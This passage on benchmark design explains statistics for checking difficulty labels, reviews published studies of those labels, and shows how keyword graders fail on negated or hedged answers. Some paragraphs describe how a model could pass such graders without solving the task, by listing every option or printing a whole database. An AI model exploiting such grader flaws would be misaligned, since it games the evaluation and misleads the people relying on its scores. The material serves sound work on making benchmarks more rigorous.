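The gap between two tiers is easy to understand but ignores any other tiers. Several statistics instead summarise the whole order in one number. The following example has six tasks, each attempted by ten models.

| Task | Label | Share of models that failed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Easy | 10% |
| B | Easy | 40% |
| C | Medium | 30% |
| D | Medium | 50% |
| E | Hard | 40% |
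| F | Hard | 90% |

The most intuitive measure is the share of differently labeled task pairs in which the task with the harder label has the higher failure rate. This is true of nine of the 12 pairs. Two pairs are in the wrong order (B and C, and D and E), and B and E tie. Counting the tie as half gives 9.5 out of 12, or 79%. Random labels would average 50%.

*Kendall's tau* uses the same pairs. It is the number in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation and −1 means a complete reversal. Here tau is 0.54. *Spearman's rho* uses the same scale, but it is the ordinary correlation between the tasks' ranks by label and their ranks by failure rate. Here rho is 0.61.

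Both correlations are hard to interpret when there are only a few tiers, because all the tasks in a tier share the same rank. With three large, equal tiers and no ties in the failure rates, even perfect labels can reach only about 0.82 on tau-b, the common version of Kendall's tau, and 0.94 on Spearman's rho. A reader who expects a maximum of 1 will underrate the labels.

A *trend test* checks whether an apparent order could be luck. The *Jonckheere-Terpstra test* compares the count of correctly ordered pairs, 9.5 in this example, with the 6 expected from random labels. Of the 90 ways to assign the labels to the six tasks, 11 give a count of 9.5 or more, so the p-value is 12%. The *Cochran-Armitage test*, which is designed for passes and failures, numbers the tiers 1, 2 and 3 and tests whether the pass rate rises or falls in a straight line with the tier number. It assumes independent results,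 so it suits a single model with one result per task, not results pooled from many models.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in the right order | How often a harder label means a higher failure rate | The size of the differences |
| Kendall's tau, Spearman's rho | The strength of the relation between labels and failure rates | The size of the differences, and which tiers are out of order |
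| Jonckheere-Terpstra test | Whether luck could explain the order | The strength of the relation, and a reversal between two tiers |
| Cochran-Armitage test | Whether luck could explain a straight-line trend in one model's pass rates | A reversal between two tiers, and any dependence between results |

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks in each tier and passes 90% of the easy tasks, 50% of the medium and 60% of the hard. The Cochran-Armitage statistic is 4.5 standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence of a trend, even though the model did worse on the medium tier than on the hard one. A designer should therefore report the gaps between neighbouring tiers alongside any single measure. For most readers, the best summary is probably the share of correctly ordered pairs, with a permutation test to check whether the result could be due to chance.

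### What can distort the order

Grader errors can create a false order, but so can several features of a benchmark that scores every answer correctly.

Tasks that every model passes or every model fails don't distinguish between models, and they made up 148 of the 406 questions on IndiaFinBench. The designer should still keep them when testing tiers, because it supports the labels if every model passes most of the easy tasks and few of the hard ones. However, pass rates bunch together near 0% and 100%, so the same difference in difficulty produces a smaller gap in pass rates there. For example, if the difficulties of two tasks differ by 1 on the scale of item response theory, a model of middling ability might pass them 62% and 38% of the time, a gap of 24 points, while a much stronger model might pass them 98% and 95% of the time, a gap of 3 points.

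Scores also bunch together at the bottom of the scale. Choi and colleagues repeated part of their calibration with other reference models, and the order held in seven of eight checks. The exception was a Korean cipher puzzle on which one model scored 11%, 18% and 0% from easy to hard. With 100 puzzles per tier, the margin of error on the 7-point reversal would be about 10 points, so the reversal may be due to chance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and whole benchmarks on one scale, cautions that its method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them.

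Guessing raises scores by different amounts depending on the answer format. A model that knows the answers to half the questions in every tier and guesses the rest would score 75% if the easy tier uses yes-or-no questions, 62.5% if the medium tier offers four options, and 50% if the hard tier asks for a written answer. Its scores would match the tier order even though the tiers are equally hard. An uneven answer key makes guessing even more effective. One type of question on IndiaFinBench asks whether two passages contradict each other, and the answer is "no" for 53 of the 62 questions. A program that always answers "no" would score 85.5%, beating two of the twelve models.

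Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of format directly in *IndustrialKnowEval*. Its 43,282 questions about industrial engineering cover four kinds of thinking, including recall, comprehension and reasoning, which the team explicitly doesn't rank by difficulty. The reasoning questions ask for every correct option. Models averaged 51% on them when only the exact set of options counted, and 85% with partial credit. Models averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, which have a single correct option, so which of the two kinds looked harder depended on the scoring rule alone.

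Wang and colleagues then converted a sample of the questions so that all of them had the same format.

| Format and grading | Recall | Comprehension | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct option | 74.0% | 80.5% | 69.5% |
| Written answer, must cover every key point | 21.9% | 14.0% | 5.9% |

Reasoning was harder than comprehension in both formats, so that difference seems real. Recall was harder than comprehension in one format and easier in the other. A designer whose tiers use different formats can run the same check on a sample of tasks.

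If difficulty tiers contain different mixes of task types, model scores can reverse the order of the tiers even when the labels are right within each type. This can happen, for example, in a benchmark that contains both lookup tasks, which are easy for models, and calculations, which are hard for them.

| | Lookup tasks passed | Calculations passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tier | 18 of 20 (90%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 58 of 100 |
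| Hard tier | 64 of 80 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72 of 100 |

The hard tier has the higher pass rate only because most of its tasks are lookups. If both tiers had equal numbers of each task type, the pass rates would be 70% for the easy tier and 60% for the hard tier. An uneven mix of task types can also make meaningless labels look right. Testing many models does not prevent this, because models tend to agree about which types are hard. Pall measured this agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), and found 0.85 across the twelve models.

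If tiers contain different mixes of task types, their scores can be compared within each type or after reweighting the tiers to a common mix. Wang and colleagues used reweighting to compare subjects rather than tiers. Models scored 9.1 points lower on metallurgy than on the other industries, but many metallurgy questions asked for exact figures, which models often get wrong. Reweighting reduced the gap to 5.4 points. A permutation test can account for task type by shuffling labels only among tasks of the same type, much as UtilityBench shuffled only within groups.

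Limits on time and computing can also make model scores follow the order of the tiers. If hard tasks take longer answers, a cap on answer length will cut off more of them, and the hard tier will seem harder than it is. Pall first capped answers at 200 to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), depending on the model, and left one model uncapped. When Pall re-ran eleven of the models with a cap of 512, ten overall scores changed by at most 4.2 points, but one rose by 10.6. Some models also ran on a different service the second time, so the cap may not explain the whole change. A designer can check for this effect by raising the limits on a sample of tasks from every tier. If the pass rate rises mainly in the hard tier, the limits were part of what made it hard. That may be acceptable if speed is part of the skill being tested, but the designer should disclose it.

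### Strong and weak models

An order that holds for weak models may not hold for strong ones. In *EuraGovExam*, Kim, Gil and colleagues (2026) checked for such changes in a benchmark of more than 8,000 civil service exam questions from South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, India and the European Union. They divided models into a top group of five, a middle group of seven and a bottom group of eleven, and compared the groups' average scores in 17 subjects. The same method would work equally well with difficulty tiers in place of subjects. They concluded that groups of subjects largely kept their relative difficulty from one group of models to the next, but they based this on a colour-coded chart and did not report a correlation.

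A correlation based on the published scores for 28 models is less reassuring. Across the 17 subjects, the average scores of the five strongest models and the eleven weakest have a Spearman correlation of only 0.32. With this few subjects, it would have to exceed about 0.48 before luck became an unlikely explanation. The hardest subject for the strong models was only the eleventh hardest for the weak ones. By contrast, the two strongest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, have a correlation of 0.89 with each other.

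Part of the disagreement comes from models that could barely do the test. Six of the eleven weakest scored below the 23.7% expected from guessing, so the order of their subject scores may reflect little more than how often they failed to give a valid answer. Without those six, the weak models' correlation with the strong models rises to 0.47. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the mix of the five regions, which differed between subjects. Most models' scores varied more by region than by subject, so a subject with many Japanese questions can be hard for a model that reads Japanese script poorly and easy for one that reads it well.

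The designer should therefore compute the gaps between tiers and run the permutation test separately for strong and weak models, because an average over all models can hide a hard tier that is no longer hard for the strongest ones.

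## What published checks of difficulty labels have found

Published checks of difficulty labels have found anything from no relation with model scores to a strong one. The result depends on how widely the tasks differ and what the designer based the labels on.

### Counting reasoning steps

One annotator with specialist experience wrote IndiaFinBench's 406 questions and labelled their difficulty by the number of reasoning steps. The 160 easy questions require finding a single fact in a passage given to the model with the question. The 182 medium questions require combining several clauses or doing a calculation, and the 64 hard questions involve several documents or complex arithmetic.

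Only three of the twelve models followed the order of the tiers, and the full results from Pall show how little the labels predicted.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Change, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 72.5% | 68.8% | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 89.0% | 84.4% | −8.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.4% | 76.4% | 73.4% | −6.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 75.0% | 79.7% | 73.4% | −1.6 |
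| Gemma 3 4B | 82.5% | 74.7% | 81.2% | −1.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 81.9% | 80.8% | 82.8% | +0.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 76.2% | 79.7% | 78.1% | +1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.4% | 76.9% | 76.6% | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 72.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.9% | 87.9% | 87.5% | +5.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82.5% | 81.9% | 89.1% | +6.6 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% | +11.2 |
| **Average** | **80.1%** | **80.2%** | **80.1%** | **0.0** |

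On average, the three tiers were about equally hard. They were in the right order of difficulty for three of the twelve models, but random labels would achieve this for about two, so the result is no evidence for the labels. About half of all random shuffles of the labels would produce a gap between the easy and hard averages at least as large as the real one, because the real gap is almost zero.

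The two largest changes are a decline for Gemini 2.5 Pro and an increase for LLaMA-3.3-70B. Both are slightly larger than their margins of error, about 13 and 10 points respectively, but the most extreme of twelve results often look more significant than they are. Pall also attributes Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline to the scoring rule, not to the questions.

Pall suggests that the hard questions state explicitly which document amends which, while a medium question often depends on one subtle qualifying phrase. A model that can follow a long chain of amendments may do better on the hard questions than on the medium ones. This could explain why Gemma 3 4B did worst on the medium tier. But LLaMA-3.3-70B, Pall's main example, did better on medium questions than on easy ones, and on average, models scored no lower on the medium tier than on the others. Pall considers this explanation the most likely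 but did not test it.

Question type predicted scores much better than the number of steps did. Models averaged 84.0% on questions about what a rule requires and 67.2% on numerical questions. Pall also gave 60 medium and hard questions to one person with no background in finance or law, who answered 9 of the 16 numerical questions correctly and 39 of the other 44. The mix of question types may have hidden an effect of the number of steps. Questions that ask whether two passages contradict each other involve two documents, so they could be labeled hard, yet models averaged 91.5% on them because the answer is nearly always "no". Comparing the difficulty tiers within each question type would show whether this happened.

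Many readers look at a hard tier because they want the questions that separate one model from another. Pall measures this directly. If k of the twelve models answer a question correctly, the question separates each of those k models from each of the 12 − k that got it wrong. The number of separated pairs is

D(k) = k(12 − k)

Twelve models form 66 pairs. A question that eleven models answer correctly separates 11 × 1 = 11 pairs (17%), and one that six models answer correctly separates 6 × 6 = 36 pairs (55%), the maximum. D is zero for the 148 questions that all the models got right or all got wrong. The 134 questions that four to nine models answered correctly account for 69% of all separations on the benchmark.

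D(k) does not measure difficulty, because a question that one model passes counts the same as a question that eleven pass. It also depends on the models tested, since a question that every current model answers correctly might still separate weaker ones. But D(k) is more useful than the total number of questions for judging how much evidence supports a small difference between two models.

### Ratings by authors and labels from generators

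The labels on IndiaFinBench came from a rule about steps. Some designers instead ask a task's writer to judge its difficulty, and others take the label from the program that generated the task. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of label with pass rates on *terminal tasks*, in which an agent types commands to install software, repair a service or process files.

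Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of terminal tasks written by people, who also rated each one easy, medium or hard. TerminalWorld-Verified contains tasks built from recordings of real terminal sessions and reviewed by people. The other three datasets in the comparison are synthetic, meaning language models generated the tasks.

| Dataset | Source of the label | Source of the pass rates | Correlation |
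|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | The task's author | 15 leaderboard submissions | −0.46 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | The task file | Eight models | About 0 |
| TMax, SETA and RST (synthetic) | Set during generation | One or two models per dataset | −0.07 to −0.11 |

A useful difficulty label should correlate negatively with the pass rate, because models should pass harder tasks less often. The author-assigned ratings in Terminal-Bench show a moderate negative correlation, though many tasks rated harder still have higher pass rates than tasks rated easier. Labels assigned when tasks were generated show almost no correlation with pass rates.

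The difference between −0.46 and −0.11 probably overstates the advantage of human authors. A pass rate based on one model is noisier than an average over 15 submissions, and noise weakens a correlation even when the labels are good. The labels in the synthetic datasets were also somewhat informative. In TMax, Gemini-3-Flash passed only one of the 59 tasks it attempted at the hardest level. Pass rates in the synthetic datasets fell mainly at the hardest level, which holds few tasks, so the drop has little effect on a correlation over the whole dataset. Such labels may identify a small group of very hard tasks without ranking the rest usefully.

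### How depth differs from work

Huang and colleagues suspected that existing measures of length and difficulty missed something important about terminal tasks. They distinguish a task's *work*, the number of operations it needs, from its *depth*, the number of turns that must happen one after another. In each turn, the agent sends a batch of commands and reads the output. It needs a new turn when it can't choose its next commands without reading that output.

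For example, an agent that has to compress 200 log files can write one script and run it in a single turn. The task takes a lot of work but has a depth of one. A web server that fails to start may need only four commands to repair. But if each repair exposes another error the agent could not have predicted, it has to stop and read the output after every command, and the depth is at least four.

The formal definition allows for what the agent doesn't know at the start, such as which version of a program the machine has. Depth is

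D* = min over π of max over e of n(π, e)

Here π is a strategy for choosing commands, e is one of the possible starting states of the machine that the agent can't tell apart before it acts, and n is the number of turns the strategy needs from that state. Depth is therefore the number of turns that the best strategy needs from the worst of these states.

Nobody can search every strategy, so Huang and colleagues estimate depth by limiting the number of turns. The limit starts at 1 turn and rises to 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. They tell the agent the limit and stop it there. The estimate is the lowest limit at which the agent passes. They use two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, with up to two attempts at each limit, and take the lower of the two models' estimates. They estimate the amount of work by counting the lines in the reference solution, excluding blank lines and comments.

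The agent has to know the turn limit, because it uses more turns than it needs when it has plenty. TMax's developers report an average of 16.3 turns per task, but the median depth of the TMax tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved was one. Across the four synthetic datasets in the full study, 94% of the solved tasks had a depth of three or less.

This method works only if the models can combine commands when they have to. Huang and colleagues tested this with artificial ten-step tasks that a script can complete in two or three turns. With a limit of three turns, both models passed all 12 attempts, while an earlier model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, passed none because it took the steps one or two at a time. In a six-step control task, the answer to each step was the key to decrypting the next, so no script could skip ahead, and no model passed in three turns.

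Huang and colleagues then checked whether depth predicts difficulty after controlling for the amount of work. They used a *rank partial correlation*, which converts values to ranks and removes the part explained by work before comparing depth with the pass rate. The correlation was −0.31 on 105 solved tasks from the two human-curated datasets, and −0.49 on the Terminal-Bench tasks alone. The ordinary number of turns had no clear relation to the pass rate after controlling for depth (+0.06, 95% interval −0.18 to +0.26).

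However, depth alone did not make tasks harder. When Huang and colleagues divided the tasks into four groups by depth and work, only the group high in both was clearly harder than the rest. Its average pass rate was at the 29th percentile for the dataset, while the other groups' averages were between the 53rd and 59th. A task with only a few dependent steps may give an agent too few chances to make a mistake.

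Depth may also partly explain the success of the human ratings. In the sample, nine of the 11 Terminal-Bench tasks that the authors had rated hard had a depth of at least two, compared with eight of the 28 rated easy or medium. On the solved tasks, the ratings correlated with depth after accounting for work (+0.55), but did not correlate significantly with work after accounting for depth. The sample is small, but these results suggest that the authors were rating how often a person has to stop and investigate, rather than how much they have to type.

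The estimate of depth comes from models' successes and failures, so it may partly reflect the difficulty it is supposed to predict. A model that solves a task only occasionally may fail twice at a turn limit that allows enough turns, which makes the task look deeper than it is. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had passed on both attempts without a strict turn limit. The correlation for the human-curated datasets strengthened to −0.43, so unreliable passes don't seem to explain the result.

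A more serious limitation is that the method cannot estimate the depth of a task that no model can pass. Huang and colleagues built 105 deeper tasks, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 54. The method gives no information about the other 51, where a difficulty label might be most useful.

### When human difficulty predicts model scores

If task authors judge difficulty by imagining how a person would do the work, measuring how real people do it should give better labels. The best evidence comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which recorded how long people took to complete each task. METR then tested 16 models released between 2019 and 2025, and each model attempted each task eight times. Average success fell by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of human time. A straight line relating success to the logarithm of human time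 accounted for about 80% of the variation in success.

This relation is much stronger than any found for the labels on terminal tasks, but METR's tasks also differ much more in length, and some took people more than four hours. Predicting that a model will do better on a two-minute task than on a four-hour one is easier than ranking two tasks that both take about 20 minutes. Averaging over weak and strong models produces a smoother decline than a single model may show. Measuring human time is expensive, because people with the right skills have to do every task, including those that take eight hours, and a reliable average requires several people per task.

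Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026) found in *How Hard is Math?* that when tasks are closer in difficulty, labels can match human scores well without predicting language models' accuracy. They collected 360 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, along with the competitors' scores. Experts had placed the problems at levels 7, 8 and 9 on a scale that runs from school contests to the hardest competitions. The levels had a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but the average accuracy of six language models stayed about the same across the three levels.

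The same models showed moderate correlations between accuracy and level on two broader collections of competition problems. The levels may therefore distinguish school problems from olympiad problems but not one Putnam problem from another. The models were also old or small, including GPT-4o mini and a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. If they failed most Putnam problems, their accuracy could not drop much further on the harder ones. Stronger models might follow the human order more closely, so a designer would need a new test before applying the result to them.

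Two studies used more models or more kinds of question, and compared human ratings with difficulty scores fitted by item response theory. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.34 between human ratings and fitted difficulty on 2,000 mathematics questions that 35 models had attempted. A simple count of failures correlated about as weakly with the human ratings, so the statistical model did not cause the weak agreement. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that several human measures had little or no positive correlation with fitted difficulty on most datasets. The correlations were weakly positive on ARC, a set of school science questions, and mostly absent or negative on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. Questions at each human difficulty level were spread about evenly across the bands of fitted difficulty, as they would be if the labels were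 random.

The clearest case of disagreement is MMAU, a benchmark in which models answer questions about speech, music and other sounds. Several experts had scored the difficulty of each of its 1,000 test questions. *Think Smart, Not Hard* (Sheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) relabelled the same questions by how many of four models answered them correctly. The paper's published accuracies imply that a question was labelled easy if three or four models were right, medium if two were, and hard if one or none was.

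| Experts' label | Easy for the models | Medium for the models | Hard for the models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97 | 68 | 93 | 258 |
| Medium | 338 | 91 | 81 | 510 |
| Hard | 92 | 55 | 85 | 232 |

Only 273 questions kept their label, slightly fewer than the 305 or so expected if the new labels had been shuffled at random. Of the questions the experts labeled easy, 36% were hard for the models, about the same as for those labeled hard (37%). The questions labeled medium were the easiest for the models, and only 16% of them were hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, scored 52% on the questions the experts labeled easy, 78% on medium and 56% on hard.

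Some of this disagreement may come from faulty questions rather than from differences between people and models. Sheng and colleagues describe the original questions and recordings as relatively poor. On a later version with clearer questions and better audio, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score rose from about 66% to 77%. If a bad recording or a wrong answer key makes every model fail a question that an expert correctly judged easy, the label computed from results measures a fault in the benchmark.

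The new labels put all four models' scores in the right order, but only because the labels were based on the models' results. Response length is better evidence because it played no part in the labelling. Under the new labels, three of the four models wrote steadily more as the questions got harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses, for example, averaged 526 tokens on easy questions, 664 on medium and 769 on hard. Under the experts' labels, its responses were longest on the easy questions. This suggests that the new labels captured something about how the models handled the questions, although a model may also write more because it is going wrong.

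### What a designer can do with labels that fail

A benchmark designer whose difficulty labels fail a check can keep the labels and publish the failure, relabel the tasks based on results, or report both the original and the results-based labels. The right choice depends mainly on how readers will use the labels.

Pall kept the labels on IndiaFinBench and reported that they had failed to predict difficulty. This took almost no effort and preserved the evidence that counting steps is a poor way to predict difficulty in this field. Moving questions between tiers until the scores fell in order would have hidden that evidence. However, later users may download the questions, select the ones marked hard and never read the warning, which would leave them with a smaller test that is no harder than the full one. Renaming the tiers "one step", "several clauses" and "several documents" would reduce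 this risk, because those names describe what the annotator judged without implying how models will perform.

Relabelling from results gives users tiers that match recent model scores. It may also be cheaper than collecting human judgments, which *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes as costly at scale. Sheng and colleagues needed only one run of four models, but with so few results, luck has a large effect on the labels. More models or repeated attempts would make the labels more stable but would cost more.

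New labels also need a new test on held-out models, which can be hard to find. Sheng and colleagues later trained several models, whose scores also followed the new labels. This was a weak test because the trained models were all modified versions of two of the four models used to set the labels.

The labels will also go out of date as models improve. This matters less in training, where labels can be updated as the model changes. Sheng and colleagues wanted to reward short reasoning on easy questions and longer reasoning on hard ones. In one version of their method, the model attempts each question eight times during training to determine how hard it currently is for that model. Six or more correct answers make the question easy, three to five make it medium, and fewer than three make it hard. In a public benchmark, however, frequent label changes make scores on the hard tier impossible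 to compare from year to year.

Reporting both labels avoids most of these losses. TerminalWorld gives one difficulty label in its task files and shows another, computed from pass rates, on its website. The labels in the files do not correlate with the pass rates, so a reader who confuses the two labels could draw the wrong conclusion about a model. A designer who publishes both should give them different names, such as "expert rating" and "share of models that failed", and state which models the second is based on and when they were run.

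The main advantage of keeping both the experts' labels and labels based on model results is that the designer can see which tasks to check from where the two disagree. On MMAU, 93 questions that experts labeled easy were hard for the models. Some may reveal a real weakness in the models, and others may have unclear recordings or wrong reference answers. At five minutes each, one person could check all 93 in about a working day. If the designer had replaced the experts' labels, these questions would have joined the hard tier, where a high failure rate looks normal.

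For most public benchmarks, reporting both is worth the extra work. A designer who can't run enough models can still publish the failure and rename the tiers. Relabelling alone makes most sense when the labels only have to work for a particular set of models for a short time, as in training.

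## Rule-based answer checks and how negation defeats them

When models fail a question that experts call easy, the cause may be the rule that marks the answers. Such a rule usually extracts the answer from the response, converts it to a standard form, and compares the result with the reference answer. The conversion, called *normalisation*, removes differences that shouldn't matter, such as capitalisation and extra spaces. An error in any of these steps can make the rule pass wrong answers or fail correct ones.

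New benchmarks still use simple content checks. *DuMateBench* (2026), which tests agents on work such as producing documents and spreadsheets, has about 1,260 fixed checks. Of these, 459 look for required content, and some of the others look for forbidden content. An agent completes a task only if its work passes every check, so a single check that wrongly rejects the work can make the agent fail the task.

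### The main kinds of rule

The table shows seven common kinds of rule, with example questions in the style of the invented server benchmark. An alias list holds different names for one answer, while an any-of list holds different answers, any one of which is enough. A *regular expression* is a pattern that describes text, such as the word "node" followed by a digit.

| Rule | Question and check | Wrong answer it accepts | Right answer it rejects |
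|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match after normalisation | How large is the log? The answer in lower case must equal "100 mb" | "100 Mb" (megabits, an eighth as much) | "0.1 GB" |
| Accepted aliases | Which database is locked? Must contain "PostgreSQL" or "Postgres" | "MySQL. Postgres is fine." | "PgSQL" |
| Any-of list | Name one service that failed. Must contain "nginx" or "redis" | "The mail service failed, but nginx kept running." | "The web server" |
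| All-of list | Why does checkout time out? Must contain "backup" and "lock" | "The backup ends before the timeouts start, and nothing is locked." | "The nightly dump ties up the orders table." |
| Regular expression | Which machine failed? Must contain "node", an optional space or hyphen, then "1" | "node 12" | "the first node" |
| Identifier set | Which servers failed? The server names in the answer must be exactly web-03 and web-07 | "All except web-03 and web-07" | "web-03 and web-07, but not web-05" |
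| Numeric range | How many orders failed? The first number must be within 1% of 20,000 | "19,850" | "Over 3 nights, 20,000" |

When exact matching makes errors, they are mostly false fails, sometimes for trivial reasons. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) tested whether long prompts about a profession improve a model's answers to science questions. In one of the question sets, ClimaQA, the model fills in a missing term about the climate, and some of the reference answers end with a stray comma. The original grader removed several punctuation marks but not commas, so it rejected "evaporation" because the reference was "evaporation,". The fault affected seven questions, which the model had each answered under five different prompts. Correcting it turned 32 of those 35 responses from fails into passes.

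Rule-based graders can also reject correct lists. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the reference answer to a mathematics problem was ten numbers, and a model gave the same ten numbers in two groups. Two of three rule-based graders rejected the response. Gupta and Joshi cite a larger audit in which four configurations of common mathematics graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently. A model's score can therefore depend heavily on grader settings that few readers see.

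The audit also found a grader that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. A tolerance that grows with the size of the answer would have this effect. Such a tolerance suits measurements but can hide an error in a count.

### Negation

A keyword check tests whether a response mentions an idea, but a response can mention an idea in order to deny it. Suppose a question asks, "Is it safe to restart the database while the backup is running?" and the correct answer is that it is safe. The simplest check is:

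```
text = lower_case(response)
if text contains "safe":
    pass
else:
    fail
```

The response "That is not safe" passes, although it means the opposite of the reference answer. "That would be unsafe" also passes, because "unsafe" ends in "safe".

A designer can fix the second error by requiring a *word boundary* on each side of the keyword, so that no letter or digit touches it. *CSI-OMIM*, which describes a search tool for genetic syndromes, uses this technique. Its rule treats "normal" as a sign that a symptom is absent, but ignores the same letters inside "abnormal". With word boundaries, however, the check for "safe" wrongly rejects "You can restart it safely". It also still accepts "not safe", because the keyword is a separate word there.

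Forbidden keywords have the opposite problem. Suppose another question asks how to free space on a server whose logs the company must keep. The designer adds a check against dangerous advice:

```
if text contains "delete the logs":
    fail
```

A check that forbids the word "delete" fails the correct response "Do not delete the logs. Compress them instead" but passes "Erase everything in the log folder", which gives the dangerous advice in other words. Negation causes false fails when a keyword is forbidden and false passes when one is required. Keyword bans are especially likely to fail careful answers, because a response has to name a mistake to warn against it.

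Negation is common in technical writing. According to *Negation and uncertainty detection in clinical texts written in Spanish*, about 20% of sentences in medical paper abstracts are negated and 12% express uncertainty. Diagnoses are likely to contain many negations because they often explain what has been ruled out. In the server benchmark, "The disk isn't full and the certificate hasn't expired" contains all the keywords for both the disk question and the certificate question, so it would pass both even though it denies both correct answers.

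### Hedged answers and lists of every option

A response can also name the right answer without committing to it. "Either the disk is full, the certificate has expired, or the backup job holds a lock" contains the keywords for all three sample questions from the server benchmark. A model could give this response to all three and pass without diagnosing anything, and a longer list could cover all twelve questions.

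Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present a checklist for benchmarks that test agents in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. If a grader searches a response for the reference text, the checklist requires that it handle negation words, that it resist answers listing every possibility, and that the reference text be complex enough that an agent can't guess it. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Two of them, τ-bench (which tests customer-service agents) and WebArena (which tests agents on websites), use this kind of search, and neither met any of the three requirements.

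Listing had a small measured effect in τ-bench. In 2% of its airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, the reference answer is text copied from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes. A different fault had a much larger effect, because 38% of the airline tasks are impossible by design and an agent that does nothing passes them. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's scores are 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points too high, but that estimate combines the effects of irrelevant extra text and of a model grader that accepts empty answers. They did not measure how much negation changed the scores on either benchmark.

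### Searching for negation words

The simplest repair is to reject any response that contains "no", "not", "never" or a similar word. This rule catches "That is not safe", but it also rejects correct answers, such as "It is not only safe but recommended", the diagnosis "The backup job's lock, not the network", or an answer to the disk question that quotes the error message "No space left on device". It still misses wrong answers that contain no negation word, such as "The safe choice is to wait until the backup ends".

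A more selective rule looks for negation only near the keyword. The best-known example is NegEx, which Chapman and colleagues published in 2001 for use on medical records. A program that searches records for a disease must not count patients whose doctors wrote that they don't have it. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* explains how NegEx works. It takes a sentence and a medical term and uses regular expressions to search for phrases from three lists:

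- Phrases that negate a term after them, such as "no signs of".
- Phrases that negate a term before them, such as "unlikely".
- Phrases that look like negations but aren't, which the program ignores.

A version for the database question, with a window of five words on each side, could look like this:

```
for each place where the whole word "safe" appears:
    before = the five words before it
    after  = the five words after it
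    if before contains "not only":
        pass
    if before contains "no", "not", "never" or "nobody":
        go to the next place
    if after contains "unlikely" or "doubtful":
        go to the next place
    pass
fail
```

This rule accepts "It is not only safe but recommended" because "not only" is on the list of false alarms. But it misses the negation in "Nobody who has read the vendor's manual would call that safe", where nine words separate "nobody" from "safe". A wider window would catch it, but would also catch more negations that apply to other words. Even with the five-word window, the rule rejects "The disk is not full, so it is safe".

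Medical researchers have faced the same problem. *The BioScope corpus* describes a system by Huang and Lowe that also analyses the grammar of each sentence, so it can find negated terms at some distance from the negation. A benchmark grader built this way would be harder to read and check.

NegEx performs well on medical text. *BioN∅T* reports that a later version, with 272 rules, found 95.9% of negated terms, that 93.3% of the terms it marked as negated really were, and that its overall accuracy was 97.7%. These figures imply that it wrongly marked about 2% of the terms that were not negated. If a grader required a keyword and used NegEx to check that the keyword wasn't negated, missed negations would cause false passes and wrongly marked terms would cause false fails.

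However, those rates may not apply to model-written answers. The first test of NegEx used 1,000 sentences from discharge summaries at one medical centre, and *Negation's Not Solved* questions whether good results on one collection of medical records carry over to others. Responses about servers differ from discharge summaries even more than another hospital's records do, so a designer would need to measure the error rates again.

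Negation is only one way to mention something without asserting it. ConText, an extension of NegEx, also identifies conditions that are hypothetical or in the past. A grader needs the same distinctions to handle "If the backup job held a lock, checkout would time out" or "A backup lock caused this last year, but we fixed it". Both responses contain the keywords, but neither claims that a lock is causing the present fault.

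### Restricting the form of the answer

The designer can ask the model to end its response with "Answer: safe" or "Answer: unsafe", so that the grader doesn't have to interpret free text. The grader reads only this line, the *answer field*, and requires an exact match. The model can then discuss risks and exceptions in the rest of the response without affecting the result.

A closed set of options makes guessing easier, and it would give too much away on an open question, such as what caused a server to fail. An open question can still use an answer field, but the grader then needs a rule that allows for different wordings. If that rule is a keyword search for "backup lock", it will accept "Answer: not the backup lock".

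An answer field also penalises models that ignore the required format. Zhu and colleagues count this as a real failure, since following instructions is part of the task. That is reasonable if the question states the format clearly. Unreadable answers were rare in Kassis's study, making up 1.8% to 2.3% of responses to one set of difficult science questions, depending on the prompt, and at most 0.2% on seven other tasks. But the code that finds the answer can also be at fault. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 percentage points.

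### Using a model as the grader

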